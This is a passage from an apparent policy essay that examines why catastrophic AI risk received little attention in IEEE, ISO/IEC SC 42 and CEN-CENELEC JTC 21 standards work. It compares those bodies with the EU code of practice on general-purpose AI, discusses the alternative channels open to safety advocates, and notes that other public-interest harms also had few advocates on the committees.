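Two cases suggest that having sympathetic participants was not enough to secure a place for catastrophic risk in standards work. Two advocates of AGI safety chaired the IEEE's committee on the subject, yet the IEEE introduced their chapter with language expressing doubt and later left it out. The Partnership on AI, which had some interest in AI safety, joined SC 42 as a liaison but had no visible effect on SC 42's documents.

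Two failures are only weak evidence that participation doesn't matter. Suppose it matters a great deal, and a small group of advocates has a 30% chance of getting catastrophic risk into any document it works on. Two such groups would both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If participation made no difference, they would both fail almost every time. Two failures should therefore only about halve the odds that participation matters.

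Even this overstates the evidence against it, because the IEEE published the chapter twice and the Partnership's officers may never have raised the subject.

In January 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, Corporate Europe Observatory warned that the process was at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which other groups could not attend. But the finished code required signatories to assess the risks that people could lose control of a model or that it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

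So a strong industry presence did not keep catastrophic risk out. One difference was that the code's independent chairs controlled its wording, as NIST's staff did for the framework, while the IEEE's AGI committee controlled only its own chapter, and the doubtful language appeared outside it. In these cases, who controlled the wording seems to have mattered more than how many people from each group took part.

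The people who wrote the code also worked under a law that required them to address systemic risk. Nobody can tell from this case alone how much they would have written about it without that requirement, or how much a different group would have written with it.

### Whether the advocates chose other channels

Some people who worried about catastrophe may have stayed out because they thought it was too early for standards. Roberts and Ziosi defend a version of this view, arguing that the established bodies should standardise well-understood "trailing-edge" problems and form partnerships with newer organisations, which can write and revise detailed technical specifications faster. The alternatives they mention include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and the government institutes that test advanced AI.

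Their interviewees also said that few organisations had adopted the international AI standards, which gave advocates another reason to go elsewhere. Some companies, including Anthropic, had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but they were exceptions. An advocate who spent three years on a standard that hardly anyone used would have achieved little.

The interviews were about bias in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi caution that the case may not represent other subjects. A bigger problem is that the Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes appeared only in 2023, so they can't explain why so few safety researchers joined SC 42 in its first five years. In those years the realistic alternatives were research, the Partnership on AI and comments to governments. Several of the groups wrote to NIST in 2019 and again in 2021, which suggests they were willing to work on standards and guidance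 when contributing was easy.

Even if people concerned about catastrophic risk chose to stay away, their absence would still matter, because it would have left the committee with no one to raise the subject. But the remedy would be different, since cheaper membership and better access to drafts would do little to attract people who thought the work was premature.

### Other harms with few advocates

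Public concerns other than catastrophic risk also had few people to speak for them. *Bias baked in* is mostly about discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and only 9% of the people it identified came from civil society groups. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises a similar concern, that JTC 21's standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms.

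SC 42 nevertheless wrote about bias, privacy and transparency, so thin representation alone can't explain why a subject was left out. Companies probably had their own reasons to raise these subjects, because a system that discriminates can bring them lawsuits and bad publicity, but no comparable reason to raise the risk of a global disaster.

If a harm has no advocates on a committee, the committee may still cover it but ask less of companies. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. A company could follow every step for checking its data and still sell a system that discriminates. Rights groups were trying to strengthen existing text, whereas anyone concerned about catastrophe would first have had to persuade the committee to write text on it.
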